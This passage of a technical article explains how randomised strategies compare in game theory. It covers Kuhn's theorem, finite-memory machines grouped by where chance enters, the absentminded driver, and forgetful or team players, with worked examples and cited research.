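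Suppose player 2's mixed policy is an even split between two plans: "*a*, and *c* if the second choice comes up" and "*b*, then *d*". If player 1 plays middle and player 2 has played *b*, player 2 must be following the second plan, so he plays *d* with certainty. If player 1 plays right, player 2 has made no earlier choice and could be following either plan, so he plays *c* half the time. He has the same information in both cases, so a behavioural policy must use the same probabilities in both and cannot match the mixed policy.

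The converse fails in more cases. In another example, a player starts out aware of only two of its four actions. If it took one of the other two, it would become aware of both but would not know which one it had taken, so the game violates perfect recall. But the player cannot choose an action it is unaware of, so this never happens, and its mixed and behavioural policies are still equivalent. Foo and Schipper recover the converse by requiring each player's awareness to stay constant along every path and each decision to offer at least two actions. They admit that constant awareness is a strong assumption, but the example shows that the converse can fail if awareness grows during play.

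Their framework also excludes slips, such as a fighter pilot pressing the wrong button without noticing. If players could take actions they were unaware of, mixed policies could produce outcomes that behavioural policies could not.

### What the agent has to keep

The proof assumes that an agent with a mixed policy can follow its plan to the end. An agent with perfect recall can do this, but a forgetful agent may not be able to. The agent in the *aa*-or-*bb* example must remember its plan even though it forgets its first action. A plan can also include instructions that a forgetful agent cannot carry out. Foo and Schipper's example is "play left after having played left", which is useless to a player who no longer knows whether it played left.

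The plan must also stay private. The proof separates the agent's factor from everyone else's, which works only if the others respond to the agent's actions and not to its draw. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who sees the agent's plan before the first round can win every round. If the agent instead draws independently and uniformly at random each round, seeing all the earlier draws tells the opponent nothing about the next one.

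A behavioural policy may need to remember the entire history, because its odds at each step can depend on all of it. A policy that just flips a coin at every step needs no memory, but Kuhn's theorem covers every mixed policy. The number of histories that might matter doubles with each binary choice, reaching 128 before the eighth. A machine with 100 memory states must treat at least two of these alike, so it lacks perfect recall, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the two kinds of policy are equally powerful.

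## What finite memory changes

Only half of Kuhn's theorem holds when the agent's memory is finite. A policy that draws at every step can still reproduce any finite-memory policy that draws once at the start, although it may need far more memory. But a finite-memory machine that draws only once, at the start, cannot reproduce the behaviour of an agent that tosses a coin at every step forever.

Replacing endless per-step draws with one initial draw can require choosing among infinitely many plans. A finite-memory agent has finitely many starting states, so its initial draw has finitely many outcomes, and its later actions can depend only on what its memory can hold.

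An agent that already draws at random at every step gains from an extra draw at the start if its memory is finite, but not if its memory is unlimited. The finite-memory agent gains more if its memory updates are random too.

### Six classes of policy

Main and Randour compared the eight three-letter codes by the policies their machines can produce, treating outcome-equivalent policies as the same. The codes form six classes, because DRR, RDR and RRR machines produce the same policies.

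| Class | Where chance can enter | Strictly stronger than | Incomparable with |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR = DRR = RDR | updates, plus the initial state or the outputs or both | RRD, DRD, RDD, DDR, DDD | none |
| RRD | initial state and outputs | DRD, RDD, DDD | DDR |
| DRD (behavioural) | outputs | RDD, DDD | DDR |
| RDD (mixed) | initial state | DDD | DDR |
| DDR | updates | DDD | RRD, DRD, RDD |
| DDD (pure) | nowhere | none | none |

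A class is strictly stronger than another if it can match every policy in the other, in every game, and also contains a policy that the other cannot match. Two classes are incomparable if each contains a policy that the other cannot match.

The relations in the table hold if the agent sees its own actions, but some fail if it does not. Main and Randour first proved the classification in 2022 for turn-based games, and their 2024 version adds games with simultaneous moves. The classification also holds if the agent sees only part of the environment's state or faces several opponents. A single opponent who controlled all the opponents' actions could do anything they can do separately, so two policies that match against this single opponent also match against the group.

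An environment with a single state, no opponent and two actions, *a* and *b*, is enough to separate all six classes. The agent chooses between the actions as in the ten-choice example, but continues forever.

### What the actions reveal about the memory

An observer can learn about a machine's hidden memory state from its actions. Cristau and colleagues describe an example with two memory states, which they call Never and Eventually. A fair coin selects one at the start, and the memory never changes after that. In Never, the machine always plays *b*. In Eventually, it tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between *a* and *b*. The initial state and the outputs are random but the memory update is deterministic, so this is an RRD machine.

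Suppose the machine has played *b* *k* times and has not yet played *a*. Never produces this history with certainty, and Eventually produces it with probability 1/2^*k*. The probability that the machine is in Eventually is therefore

$$\frac{\frac12 \cdot \frac{1}{2^k}}{\frac12 + \frac12\cdot\frac{1}{2^k}} = \frac{1}{2^k+1}$$

In Eventually, the machine plays *a* half the time, so after *k* *b*'s and no *a*, its next action is *a* with probability 1/(2(2^*k* + 1)). This probability starts at 1/4, falls to 1/6, 1/10 and 1/18 over the first three *b*'s, and is 1/2,050 after ten. A single *a* proves that the machine is in Eventually, so the probability of *a* is 1/2 at every step from then on.

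The same reasoning works for any machine. Let $\mu(m)$ be the probability of memory state $m$ given the history so far. Let $o$ stand for the output rule and $u$ for the update rule. After the agent plays $a$ in environment state $s$, the new probability of $m$ is

$$\mu'(m) = \frac{\sum_{m'} \mu(m')\, o(a \mid m', s)\, u(m \mid m', s, a)}{\sum_{m'} \mu(m')\, o(a \mid m', s)}$$

The formula omits the opponent's action, which the update rule can also use. The denominator is the probability that the machine plays $a$ after this history. Outcome-equivalence depends only on these action probabilities, so two machines can be equivalent even if their memory states have nothing in common.

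### Replacing one source of chance with another

An RDD machine has a finite number of possible starting states, and each gives one pure policy. The equivalent DRD machine simulates all these policies in parallel. For each starting state, it stores either the memory state that the RDD machine would have reached by now or a mark showing that the agent's actions have ruled out that starting state. At each step, it applies Kuhn's quotient to the starting states that remain.

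For example, the agent that flips one coin per run becomes a DRD machine with three memory states. In the initial state, both letters are still possible and the machine plays each with probability 1/2. It then moves to "only *a* is possible" or "only *b* is possible" and repeats that letter forever.

If the RDD machine has *n* memory states and *r* possible starts, this construction can use up to (*n* + 1)^*r* memory states. Main and Randour prove that exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable. Their game on a graph is equivalent to a guessing game:

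- The agent draws a secret number from 1 to *n* at the start.
- The opponent can ask "Is it 3?", "Is it 7?" and so on, as often as it likes, and the agent answers truthfully.
- When the opponent finally asks for the number, the agent names it.

The RDD machine needs *n* memory states, one for each secret number. A DRD machine has no secret number, so it has to generate its answers during play. It answers yes to the opponent's first question with probability 1/*n*. If it has answered no to 3 and 7, it must never name either of them and must give the remaining numbers equal odds, so it has to remember exactly which numbers it has denied.

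There are 2^*n* − 1 sets of denied numbers that leave at least one number possible, and each set requires different odds when the opponent asks for the number. Because a DRD machine's initial state and updates are deterministic, each history leads to one memory state, which fixes the odds of the next action. The machine therefore needs at least 2^*n* − 1 memory states. For *n* = 20, that is 1,048,575 states instead of 20. The same bound holds without an opponent if the environment picks the questions at random.

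In other tasks, drawing at every step saves memory. Suppose an agent starts in a corridor, returns there after each visit to the left or right room, and must keep visiting both rooms forever. A pure policy needs two memory states to alternate. An initial draw doesn't help, because every pure policy in the mixture would still have to visit both rooms. An agent that tosses a coin each time it is in the corridor needs only one memory state, and it visits both rooms infinitely often with probability 1. Cristau and colleagues report results of this kind for a broad family of goals that depend on which states are visited infinitely often.

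#### Removing the random start

A machine whose updates can be random doesn't need a random initial state if it has one extra memory state. The new machine starts in the extra state and chooses its first action with the old machine's probabilities, averaged over the old machine's random initial state. It then moves to one of the old memory states, with the probabilities that an observer would assign to them after seeing the first action. From then on it behaves exactly like the old machine.

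For the machine with Never and Eventually, the extra state plays *a* with probability 1/4. After an *a*, the machine jumps to Eventually. After a *b*, it jumps to Never with probability 2/3 and to Eventually with probability 1/3.

#### Removing the random outputs

A machine with random updates can also do without random outputs, by choosing each action one step early, when it draws its next memory state. Because it has not yet observed the next environment state, it must draw a rule that gives an action for every environment state. Main and Randour point out that a naive version multiplies the number of memory states by the number of possible rules. With ten environment states and four actions, there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 rules.

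The cumulative rule, which can also turn a random number into a token, avoids most of this growth. The machine draws one number between 0 and 1 and uses it for every environment state. The paper's example has three states and three actions. Actions 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and 0 in state X; 1/3 each in state Y; and 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 in state Z.

| Random number | Probability | Action in X | Action in Y | Action in Z |
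|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/6 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 1/3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The machine draws only four of the 27 possible rules, and each column gives the right probabilities. For example, the machine plays action 2 in state Y with probability 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. The rules link the actions in different states, but this doesn't affect behaviour because the machine uses each rule in only one state before drawing a new one.

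Each environment state divides the line from 0 to 1 in at most |*A*| − 1 places, where |*A*| is the number of actions. With |*S*| environment states, there are at most |*S*|(|*A*| − 1) + 1 intervals, so a machine with |*M*| memory states needs at most

$$|M| \cdot \bigl(|S|\,(|A|-1)+1\bigr)$$

memory states after the change. With ten environment states and four actions, the memory grows by a factor of at most 31. The fair coin grows from one memory state to two, one for each letter, and the machine jumps to either with probability 1/2 at every step.

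These two constructions explain why DRR, RDR and RRR form a single class. DDR is outside this class because a DDR machine's first action depends only on the starting state. This is the only restriction, since combining the two constructions gives an equivalent DDR machine for any policy in the top class whose first action is deterministic from every starting state.

### What each class cannot do

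In the one-state environment, a pure machine can produce only one sequence, while the agent that flips one coin per run can produce two. A DDR machine cannot match that agent either, because its first action is fixed, whereas the agent's is random. The difference matters when a task sets a required probability for each of several outcomes. Main and Randour describe a junction with one destination on each side, where the agent must reach each destination with probability at least 1/2. A pure policy always reaches the same destination, so the agent needs a random draw to meet both requirements.

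#### A fair coin for ever

A DRD machine with one memory state can toss a fair coin at every step, but no RDD machine of any finite size can do the same. In the one-state environment, the starting state of an RDD machine determines the whole infinite sequence of actions, so a machine with *n* memory states can produce at most *n* sequences. At least one of these sequences must have positive probability, whereas tossing a fair coin forever gives every infinite sequence probability zero. The same limit applies to a pseudorandom generator with a randomly drawn seed.

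This limit can keep the agent from winning a game. Suppose the agent and an opponent each choose *a* or *b* at the same time in each round. The agent wins as soon as the choices match, and otherwise they play another round. An agent that tosses a fair coin each round matches with probability 1/2 whatever the opponent does. The chance that it still hasn't won after *k* rounds is 1/2^*k*, so it eventually wins with probability 1.

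An RDD machine cannot guarantee this. The opponent can pick one of the machine's possible starting states and always play the opposite of what the machine would play from that state. If the machine did start there, their choices never match. With *n* memory states, at least one start has probability 1/*n* or more, so the machine cannot guarantee a win with probability above 1 − 1/*n*. It can reach this bound by choosing with equal probability among *n* different sequences, because the opponent can avoid matching only one of them forever.

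Main and Randour cite a theorem about games like this one, where the agent tries to reach a target and both sides move simultaneously. By this theorem, if the agent can guarantee some probability of reaching the target, it can guarantee the same probability with a memoryless per-step policy, which has only one memory state.

#### Odds that keep shrinking

The machine with Never and Eventually shows that an RRD machine can behave in a way no finite DRD machine can. Its probability of playing *a* after *k* *b*'s is 1/(2(2^*k* + 1)), which is different for every *k*. In the one-state environment, a DRD machine with *n* memory states can use at most *n* different probabilities of playing *a*, because each history leads to exactly one memory state. No finite DRD machine can therefore produce the infinite sequence 1/4, 1/6, 1/10, .... By Kuhn's theorem, a behavioural policy with unlimited memory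 can produce it, by counting the *b*'s.

Because the odds shrink, the machine can have a positive chance of playing *a* at every step and still have a 1/2 chance of never playing it. A DRD machine has only finitely many odds, so if its chance of playing *a* were positive at every step, that chance would never fall below the smallest positive one, and the machine would eventually play *a* with probability 1.

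In the snowball game, one player needs this combination. The thrower has one snowball, and a hiding runner wants to get home without being hit. In each round, the thrower throws or waits while the runner runs or hides.

| | Runner runs | Runner hides |
|---|---|---|
| Thrower throws | the thrower wins | the runner wins |
| Thrower waits | the runner wins | another round |

If the runner hides for ever and the thrower never throws, the thrower wins.

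If the runner runs with probability 0.01 in each round, he wins with probability at least 0.99, and the thrower's best reply is to throw immediately. But the runner has no policy that wins with probability 1 against every thrower. The thrower has to find a single policy that has some chance of winning against every runner.

A thrower with an RDD machine cannot do this. While both players keep waiting and hiding, a pure machine with *n* memory states must repeat a state within *n* rounds. If it hasn't thrown by then, it never will. The runner can therefore always win by hiding for *n* rounds and then running.

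A DRD machine fails too. Its memory also enters a loop while nothing happens. If it has a positive chance of throwing somewhere in the loop, a runner who keeps hiding will see it throw with probability 1, and then he wins. If it never throws in the loop, the runner can hide until the loop begins and then run. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman showed in 1998 that a behavioural policy for the thrower needs infinite memory, because its probability of throwing must fall towards zero without reaching it.

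Cristau and colleagues solve the thrower's problem with two memory states, Never and Eventually, where *a* means throw and *b* means wait. If the runner might hide for ever, the thrower might be in Never, and then she wins. If the runner might run in some round *k*, the thrower has probability 1/2^(*k*+1) of first throwing in that round. She therefore has a positive chance against every runner, but it may be tiny. Against a runner who runs in round 20, it is about one in two million.

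The idea extends to every game with simultaneous moves in which the agent wins by avoiding bad states forever. If any policy gives the agent a positive chance of winning against every opponent, Cristau and colleagues find one that does so with two memory states. They rank the game's states by how safe they are. The agent plays a cautious action in one memory state and chooses among all actions with equal probability in the other. It picks its memory state at random again whenever the game moves to a state with a different rank.

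Main and Randour show that the agent can make all these draws at the start, one for each intermediate rank, so RRD is enough. Their machine needs 2^*r* memory states for *r* intermediate ranks. Hidden draws also make a policy harder to check. Cristau and colleagues cite a proof that, even for simple games of this kind, no algorithm can always decide whether a given policy with hidden draws has a positive chance of winning.

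#### Behaviour that resets

An RRD machine makes its hidden choice only once. Main and Randour's example of a policy beyond its reach makes a new hidden choice after every *a*. The easiest version to follow has three memory states:

- In Start, the machine plays *b*, then moves to Never or Eventually with equal odds.
- In Never, it plays *b* for ever.
- In Eventually, it tosses a fair coin at each step. It stays there after a *b* and returns to Start after an *a*.

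The outputs in Eventually are random, so this version is a DRR machine. Splitting Eventually into one memory state for each letter gives an equivalent DDR machine with four states. When it leaves Start, it moves to Never with probability 1/2 and to each half of Eventually with probability 1/4.

After *k* ≥ 1 consecutive *b*'s since the start or the last *a*, the machine plays *a* with probability 1/(2^*k* + 2), which gives 1/4, 1/6, 1/10 and so on. Each *a* proves that the machine has returned to Start, and the series begins again after the next *b*. Each time it returns, the chance that it never plays another *a* is 1/2.

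An RRD machine cannot match this. Its updates are deterministic, so each memory state it could be in, given its actions so far, leads to exactly one next state. The set of possible states can therefore shrink during a run but never grow.

Under the resetting policy, the set of possible memory states must keep shrinking. After each *a*, there must be a positive chance that the machine never plays *a* again, even though *a* remains possible after every later *b*. At some point, the set must therefore contain a memory state that gives *a* no chance. Otherwise the chance of *a* would always be at least some fixed positive amount, and the machine would be certain to play *a* again eventually. If the machine plays *a* at that point, this rules out the memory state that could not have produced it. A machine with *n* memory states can lose states this way fewer than *n* times, but the resetting policy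 has a positive chance of playing any number of *a*'s.

This limit has a practical consequence in a game with three targets, which Main and Randour take from a 2013 paper by Chen and colleagues. The agent must reach each target with probability at least 1/3. The opponent can send the run around a loop any number of times before the agent chooses left or right. At one of these choice points, the agent must go right with probability exactly 2/3 after no loops, 1/3 after one, 1/6 after two, and so on.

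An RRD machine could produce shrinking odds in the snowball game because every wait was evidence about its memory state. In this game, the agent has only one available action while it goes round the loop, so its actions give no evidence about its memory state. Deterministic updates only move the initial probabilities between memory states or add them together, so they can produce only finitely many different odds. With random updates, the machine can leave a memory state with probability 1/2 on each loop, which halves the odds as required. Main and Randour show that a DDR machine can meet all three targets.

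### When approximate equality is enough

Main and Randour call outcome-equivalence a very strong criterion, because a policy from a weaker class may do just as well at a particular task. Their separations require exactly equal probabilities, runs that never end, and a machine of fixed size.

If every run ends within a known number of steps, there are finitely many histories and plans, and a large enough machine can store them all. Kuhn's theorem then applies in both directions, so RDD, DRD, RRD and the top class can produce the same policies. DDR remains weaker because its first action cannot be random. The machines can still differ enormously in size, as the agent with the cards and the agent with ten coins do.

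Over endless runs, some of the separations disappear when small errors are acceptable. A DRD machine can imitate the machine with Never and Eventually by counting *b*'s and matching its odds at each step until it plays *a* or reaches 20 *b*'s. Once it plays *a*, it tosses a fair coin at every later step. If its first 20 actions are all *b*, it plays *b* forever. This takes 22 memory states. The imitation fails only if the original would have played its first *a* after 20 or more *b*'s, which has probability 1/2^21, or about one in two million. The probability of any event, even one that depends on the whole endless run, therefore differs between the two machines by at most this amount.

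The imitation still fails at the thrower's task in the snowball game, because a runner who hides for 20 rounds and then runs beats it every time. Against the original machine, the same runner would lose about once in four million games. The exact separation therefore depends on the difference between a very small probability and zero.

Counting also works for the resetting policy. A DRD machine with 21 memory states can count the *b*'s since the last *a* and switch to playing only *b* when the count reaches 20. The machine begins two counts per run on average, and each has about a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, so the total error is at most about one in 500,000. Both imitations work because the original policies eventually settle into playing the same letter or tossing a fair coin. If a policy's odds kept changing forever, small errors at each step could add up to a large one.

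The gap between RDD and DRD does not close in this way. An RDD machine with 1,000 memory states can produce at most 1,000 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of twenty letters. A fair coin produces one of those 1,000 sequences less than 0.1% of the time, and this probability shrinks as the sequences get longer. But the machine may still do well at a particular task, such as the game of matching choices, where 1,000 memory states are enough to guarantee a 99.9% chance of winning.

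#### Several goals at once

The game with three targets belongs to a family in which the agent must reach each of several targets with at least a given probability, whatever the opponent does. Main and Randour report that if any policy can guarantee the required probabilities, then for every ε > 0 there is a DRD machine that falls short of each of them by at most ε.

*Approximating Values of Generalized-Reachability Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm for turn-based games that approximates, to any chosen precision, the combinations of probabilities the agent can guarantee. The algorithm keeps an inner and an outer estimate that move closer together, so a user can stop it at any time and see how large the remaining error could be.

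The exact problem is harder. Ashok and colleagues note that an exact policy may need infinite memory and use arbitrarily small action probabilities. They leave open whether an algorithm can always decide if the agent can meet a given set of requirements exactly. Main and Randour add that, when an exact solution exists, nobody knows whether finite-memory machines are always enough, even with chance in all three places.

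Without an opponent, a single draw at the start can achieve much more. In *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, Main and Randour (2025) study environments where the agent has *d* measures of performance and only their expected values matter. A measure can be a discounted reward, a long-run average or the probability of any chosen event. They prove that a mixture of at most *d* + 1 pure policies can match any policy's expected values exactly if each measure has a finite expected value under every policy. If some expected values can be infinite but are always well defined, such mixtures can still come as close as desired.

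One example is a commuter who can cycle or wait for a train during a strike. She wants more than a 90% chance of arriving within 40 minutes and an average journey of less than 27 minutes. No pure policy achieves both, but she can do so by choosing at random, before she sets out, whether to keep trying the train or to try it twice and then cycle.

The pure policies in such a mixture may need unlimited memory. For many standard goals, they need only finite memory, and Main and Randour conclude that an RDD machine is then enough, even though RDD is one of the weakest classes.

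This is consistent with the limit on fair coin-tossing, because the number of plans grows with the number of quantities that must match. Two plans are enough to match the expected number of *a*'s in ten fair tosses. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, whose probabilities sum to 1, so matching all of them means matching 1,023 separate probabilities. The bound of *d* + 1 then gives 1,024 plans, one for each sequence.

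## Agents that forget their own actions

The ranking of finite-memory policies in the last section assumes that the agent can see its own actions. If it can't, making one random draw at the start and making one at every step can each produce behaviour that the other can't. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways of forgetting. A forgetful agent knows that it has acted but not what it did or saw, whereas an absent-minded agent does not know whether it has acted. Absent-mindedness favours drawing at every step, while forgetfulness favours a single draw that the agent keeps.

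### The absentminded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the standard example. A motorway has two exits that look identical, and a driver who reaches one cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. In the version that Fox and colleagues use, the payoff is 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second, and 1 for taking neither.

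Both exits belong to the same information set, so the driver has only two pure policies. Always exiting gives a payoff of 0, and always continuing gives 1. Under a mixed policy, he picks one of these at random before he sets out, so his payoff is at most 1. To get 4, he must continue at the first exit and leave at the second, which neither pure policy does.

If he instead continues with probability $p$ at each exit, drawing afresh each time, his expected payoff is

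$$V(p) = 0\cdot(1-p) + 4\cdot p(1-p) + 1\cdot p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

The best value is $p = 2/3$. He then takes the first exit with probability 1/3, the second with probability 2/9, and misses both with probability 4/9, for an expected payoff of 8/9 + 4/9 = 4/3. No other value of $p$ does as well, because

$$\tfrac43 - V(p) = 3\left(p - \tfrac23\right)^2$$

and a square is never negative.

In some games a mixed policy earns nothing. Cristau and colleagues describe a driver who succeeds only if he stays on the road at the first junction and leaves at the second. Every mixture of his two pure policies always fails, but tossing a fair coin at each junction succeeds a quarter of the time. Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, use a version with three junctions, where the reward is 6 for continuing twice and then leaving, and 0 otherwise. Both pure policies again earn 0, but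 continuing with probability 2/3 at each junction earns 6 × 4/9 × 1/3 = 8/9 on average.

One half of Kuhn's theorem allows per-step draws to be replaced with a single draw. It does not cover these drivers, because a list of actions drawn in advance would have only one entry for all the exits.

If he tried to do better by drawing several random numbers at home and using the next one at each exit, he would have to keep his place in the list. He would then know which exit he had reached, so he could simply leave at the second one and earn 4 every time.

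A device in the car could track the driver's position in a random sequence and show him only the next number. If it runs a pseudorandom generator from a randomly drawn seed, the driver is sampling at every step as far as he can tell, and he earns about 4/3 on average. If the device restarts from the same seed at each exit, it shows him the same number twice, so he can only mix his two pure policies. A fixed seed gives the same result on every trip. For example, the classic generator that multiplies its state by 16,807 produces 0.0966 and then 0.8340 from the seed 12345, so a driver who continues whenever the number is below 2/3 takes the second exit and earns 4. Testing him only on that seed would overestimate his average payoff by a factor of three.

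All of this concerns the plan the driver makes before setting out. Piccione and Rubinstein argued that the best plan can conflict with what he wants to do once he reaches an exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, denied that there was any paradox or inconsistency. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) responded to them and other critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*.

Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, study games in which a player always knows how many moves there have been so far. Such a player can't be absent-minded, so every behavioural policy has an equivalent mixed policy, and per-step draws have no advantage over a single seed. But if the player forgets its own actions, some mixed policies have no equivalent behavioural policy.

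### A draw that the agent has to keep

The earlier agent that plays *aa* or *bb* has a clock but no record of its own actions, so it needs to toss a coin once and remember the result.

Tewolde and colleagues use a penalty shoot-out to show how much this can matter against an opponent. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before she kicks, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. She scores if and only if her two choices match and the goalkeeper jumps the other way.

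If she tosses a fair coin for each choice, the choices agree half the time. The goalkeeper guesses wrong in half of those cases, so she scores with probability 1/4. She cannot guarantee more with independent choices. Suppose she chooses left with probability $x$ the first time and $y$ the second. She then shoots left with probability $xy$ and right with probability $(1-x)(1-y)$. The goalkeeper can cover the likelier side, so she scores with only the smaller of these probabilities. Their product is $x(1-x)\cdot y(1-y)$, which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4.

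If she tosses one coin before the whistle and uses it for both choices, she scores with probability 1/2 whatever the goalkeeper does.

This game also has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies, meaning that in every pair of such policies, at least one side can gain by changing its own. If the goalkeeper jumps each way half the time, the shooter does better to choose left both times, since her choices then always agree. But if she always shoots left, the goalkeeper should always jump left, and then she should switch to the right. With mixed policies, the game has an equilibrium in which each side tosses one coin. Fox and colleagues use a similar pair of coin games to show that either kind of forgetting can leave a game without a behavioural equilibrium.

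### A game that needs a new coin in every round

The shooter needs only one coin toss. Cristau and colleagues constructed a game in which the agent must keep tossing and also remember each result for a short time. Each round has two steps:

- In the first step, the agent and an opponent each choose *a* or *b* at the same time. If the letters differ, the agent's second letter has no effect and a new round begins.
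- If the letters match, the agent has to play the same letter again in the second step. It reaches the target if it does, and loses for good if it doesn't.

The agent can count steps but cannot see its own letters. In the second step, it does not know whether the first letters matched.

Suppose the agent has a behavioural policy that plays *a* with probability $p$ in the first step of some round. An opponent who knows the policy can play *a* with probability $1-p$. Both then play *a* with probability $p(1-p)$, and both play *b* with the same probability. If the agent plays *a* with probability $r$ in the second step, the probability that it reaches the target in this round is

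$$p(1-p)\,r + p(1-p)(1-r) = p(1-p)$$

The agent loses in this round with probability $p(1-p)(1-r) + p(1-p)\,r$, which is also $p(1-p)$. It is therefore as likely to lose as to win in every round, whatever $p$ and $r$ are, so its overall chance of reaching the target is at most 1/2.

A mixed policy wins with probability 1. Before the game, the agent tosses a fair coin for each round and writes down *aa* or *bb*. It never changes letter within a round, so it cannot lose. Its first letter matches the opponent's with probability 1/2 in every round, so the chance that it hasn't reached the target after $k$ rounds is $1/2^k$.

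The difference is even larger if play resumes after each success and the agent must reach the target infinitely often. Under a behavioural policy, each further success comes with an equal risk of losing, so the probability of at least $n$ successes is at most $1/2^n$, and the probability of succeeding infinitely often is 0. The mixed policy still wins with probability 1.

#### Why finite mixtures fail

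The winning mixed policy needs an infinite sequence of coin tosses, but an RDD machine has only finitely many plans. The opponent can defeat the most likely plan by playing the opposite of that plan's first letter in every round, as in the last section's game of matching choices. A mixture of $n$ plans therefore cannot guarantee a win with probability above 1 − 1/*n*, although large enough mixtures can come as close to certainty as desired.

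In the version with repeated successes, a finite mixture of $n$ plans has no chance against an opponent who can see when the letters match. The opponent begins by opposing one plan. A match proves that the agent is following a different plan, so the opponent switches to opposing one of those that remain. After at most $n-1$ matches only one plan is left, and the opponent can avoid matching it forever.

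#### How four memory states succeed

Cristau and colleagues solve both versions with a machine that has four memory states and random updates.

| Memory state | Action | Next memory state |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, first step | *a* | *a*, second step |
| *b*, first step | *b* | *b*, second step |
| *a*, second step | *a* | *a* or *b*, first step, with equal odds |
| *b*, second step | *b* | *a* or *b*, first step, with equal odds |

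The machine starts in one of the two first-step states at random. It keeps each coin toss for the two steps of a round and then replaces it with a new one, so it never needs to store the endless list. The random start isn't essential, because if the machine always started with *a*, the opponent could avoid a match in the first round but would have no advantage in later rounds. Random updates alone are therefore enough to win a game that neither finite-memory mixed policies nor behavioural policies can win with certainty.

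In this game the agent cannot see its position either. Cristau and colleagues left open whether behavioural policies can always achieve the same chance of winning as mixed policies when the agent sees its position in full and only its actions are hidden. Behavioural policies cannot imitate every mixed policy in such games, but a different behavioural policy might give the same chance of winning.

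### The classification without visible actions

Main and Randour compared the classes of finite-memory policy for agents that may be unable to see their own actions. Their machines still receive an observation at every step, so they can count steps, and the comparison therefore doesn't cover the absentminded driver.

With visible actions there were six classes, held together by three constructions. Two of these depend on seeing the actions:

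- To imitate an RDD machine, a DRD machine keeps track of which starting states the agent's actions have ruled out. If it can't see the actions, it can't rule anything out, so DRD machines no longer match every RDD machine.
- To do without a random start, a DRR machine plays its first action from an extra memory state and then uses that action to decide where to jump. It can't do this if the action is hidden, so DRR is now weaker than RRR.
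- To do without random outputs, an RDR machine draws each action one step early and stores it in memory. It never has to look at the action afterwards, so RDR and RRR still produce the same policies.

This leaves seven classes.

| Class | Strictly stronger than | Incomparable with |
|---|---|---|
| RRR = RDR | all the others | none |
| DRR | DRD, DDR, DDD | RRD, RDD |
| RRD | DRD, RDD, DDD | DRR, DDR |
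| DRD (behavioural) | DDD | RDD, DDR |
| RDD (mixed) | DDD | DRR, DRD, DDR |
| DDR | DDD | RRD, DRD, RDD |
| DDD (pure) | none | none |

When finite-memory agents can see their own actions, behavioural policies (DRD machines) are strictly stronger than mixed policies (RDD machines). When they cannot, the two are incomparable. RDD machines still cannot randomise at every step forever, and DRD machines cannot choose *a* or *b* at even odds and then repeat that choice forever.

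Main and Randour prove that even a DRR machine can't reproduce that policy. The machine has a single starting state, from which it must play *a* with probability 1/2. Its update rule then receives the same observation whether it played *a* or *b*, so the probability of each next memory state is the same in both cases. The machine is therefore equally likely to play *a* next in either case, whereas the policy always plays *a* after *a* and never plays it after *b*.

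The difficulty is making the first action both random and consistent with the later ones. A DDR machine can play *a* first, draw a letter when it updates its memory, and repeat that letter from then on. No DRD machine can do even this, because it can't carry the result of a random draw from one step to the next.

Random outputs add nothing here when the start and the updates are already random. If a machine's outputs are deterministic, its memory state and observation determine its action, so the machine can record the action without seeing it. A machine that draws its action only as it acts has no record of the result afterwards. An agent that cannot see its own actions should therefore draw the action first, store it and then act on it.

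### A coin shared between earlier and later selves

Heymann and colleagues treated a player as a team with one member for each decision. Carminati and colleagues make the comparison exact for zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Any two-player zero-sum game with forgetful players can be turned into a team game by giving each information set to a different team member. A behavioural policy corresponds to a team whose members each toss their own coins in private. A mixed policy corresponds to a team that tosses coins together before the game, so that each member remembers the shared result even though they cannot talk during play.

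Carminati and colleagues illustrate the value of the shared coin with a signalling game. Only the first player sees a random bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. She then publicly announces one bit. Her teammate and an opponent each guess the original bit, and the team wins only if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong.

Without a shared coin, the announcement helps the opponent as much as it helps the teammate, and the team can guarantee only a one-in-four chance of winning. If the teammates secretly toss a coin before the game, the first player can announce the true bit on heads and the opposite bit on tails. Her teammate knows how the coin landed and can always recover the bit. The opponent learns nothing from the announcement and has to guess, so the team wins half the time.

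We can treat the two teammates as one forgetful player who sees the bit, leaves herself a note that everyone can see, and then forgets the bit. She uses the coin as the key to encode the note. The coin carries no information about the bit, but it lets her decode the note, which the opponent can't do.

Fox and colleagues show these differences in diagrams of what depends on what. For a mixed policy, they add a variable for the initial draw, with an arrow to each of the agent's decisions, which a behavioural policy lacks. A forgetful agent with a behavioural policy has a separate decision rule for each decision, whereas the absentminded driver has one rule with two arrows, each standing for an independent draw. The diagrams also cover general policies, which use chance both at the start and along the way.

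### Can a forgetful agent keep a draw?

Some researchers object that a mixed policy gives a forgetful agent memory it isn't supposed to have. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, consider only behavioural policies because coordinating actions across information sets implicitly requires memory. Tewolde and colleagues set mixed policies aside for the same reason. In the shoot-out, a shooter who can remember the result of a coin toss could presumably also remember which way she chose.

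The objection is weaker when the forgetting has a specific cause. Team members can agree on a coin toss before they separate, even if they cannot communicate afterwards. An agent may also forget by design. Tewolde and colleagues mention a driving assistant that must judge a driver's skill but is not allowed to store information about the driver. A random number drawn before the journey contains no such information, so such a privacy rule need not prevent the assistant from keeping it. Whether an agent can use a mixed policy therefore depends on what it can carry from one decision to the next.

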